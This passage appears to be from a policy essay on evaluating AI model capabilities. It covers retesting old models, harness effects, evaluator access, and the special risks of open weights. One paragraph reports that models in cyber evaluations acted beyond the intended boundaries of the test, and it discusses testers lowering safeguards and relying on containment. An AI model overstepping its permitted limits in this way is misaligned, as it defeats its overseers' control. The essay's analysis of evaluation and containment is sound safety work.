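All these measures take money and attention that developers and regulators could use for new models instead. That may be the better use if the base model remains the main constraint on what a system can do. In several programming tests, the choice of model affected the scores more than the choice of harness did, which supports this view. If it is right, a developer that carefully tests each new model would catch most of the important changes.

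The objection is less convincing for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 37 points when only the harness changed. Goemans and colleagues suggest that as models become more competent, simple additions help them less, but complex systems with many tools and steps may help them more, which could reconcile such results. If so, a small gain from a better command line is weak evidence about how much an elaborate system of agents would add.

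A better argument for concentrating on new models is that they often make old ones irrelevant. A newly discovered ability in a weaker model adds little danger if the same people can already use a stronger one. But if the stronger model has better safeguards, an attacker may prefer the weaker one. Developers could therefore limit retesting to models that people can use with weaker safeguards than the newest model has.

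The cost of repeating standard tests is manageable. A run of AISI's 71 exercises costs $3,600, so a company could retest ten old models four times a year for $144,000, plus staff time. Tests with human experts cost far more per task, and designing a good harness for each model takes skilled people who are also needed for the next release.

Access is more of a problem for outsiders. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a company's servers cannot fine-tune a copy of the model and may not see its reasoning. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see reasoning records since GPT-5, and Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies, with access like an employee's. Wider access takes staff time and can expose the company's trade secrets. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers nearly complete risk reports in certain cases. Reviewers can use these reports to check the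 company's reasoning, but not to try a harness of their own.

The hardest objection is that testers have to make dangerous tests safe. They can't let a model help grow a pathogen or attack a hospital's computers to see whether it could, so they use a harmless substitute or a simulated network, which leaves out some of what a real attacker would have. For instance, a model tested on a simulated network without internet access can't use any of the tools that someone might publish online.

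Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had identified incidents during cyber evaluations in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of the test. OpenAI attributed these incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, and to the growing abilities of recent models. In some cyber evaluations, testers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. This is good practice for finding latent capabilities, but testers are then running the most dangerous version of the model with the best tools they can find. They rely on the test environment to contain it, so containment has to get stronger as elicitation improves.

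### When the weights are public

Most of the remedies above work only while the developer controls the model. If testers discover a dangerous ability in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, limit the budget, restrict some customers or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded. It also cannot see how they use the model, and they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. A capability that the tests missed will remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

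For a model whose weights can be downloaded, the set $\mathcal{A}(r,t)$ has to cover everyone who can download it, and $t is years rather than the months until the next review. Testing has to include fine-tuning a copy, since users can do the same training. A larger margin is also reasonable, because the developer can't correct it later.

Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards of a leading commercial model may therefore be able to spend more on running an open one instead.

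If a private model's weights are stolen, it can become much like an open model. METR's guidelines treat published and stolen weights alike here, so a developer with weak security should test as if its weights might be stolen. Mathur reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. If the protection works, the company can still respond to whatever its tests have missed.

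Open weights also help with the search for unused abilities, because anyone can fine-tune a copy, examine its internal activity and try new harnesses on it without a company's permission. More people will therefore search, and they may find these abilities sooner. But attackers can search too, and they need not tell anyone what they find.

A developer that wants these advantages could offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch what users and outside testers achieve with it, and only then publish the weights. This would catch some of the abilities that people discover soon after a release, while the developer could still decide to withhold the weights, but it would not catch abilities that depend on tools that take years to arrive.

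Retesting a model after its weights are public still has some value because the developer, though unable to remove a newly found ability, can warn people who might be harmed by it. If the model can find security flaws, software companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own programs. If the ability concerns biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more carefully. Goemans and colleagues recommend this kind of resilience as a complement to all other measures, but for open models it may be the only remedy left.
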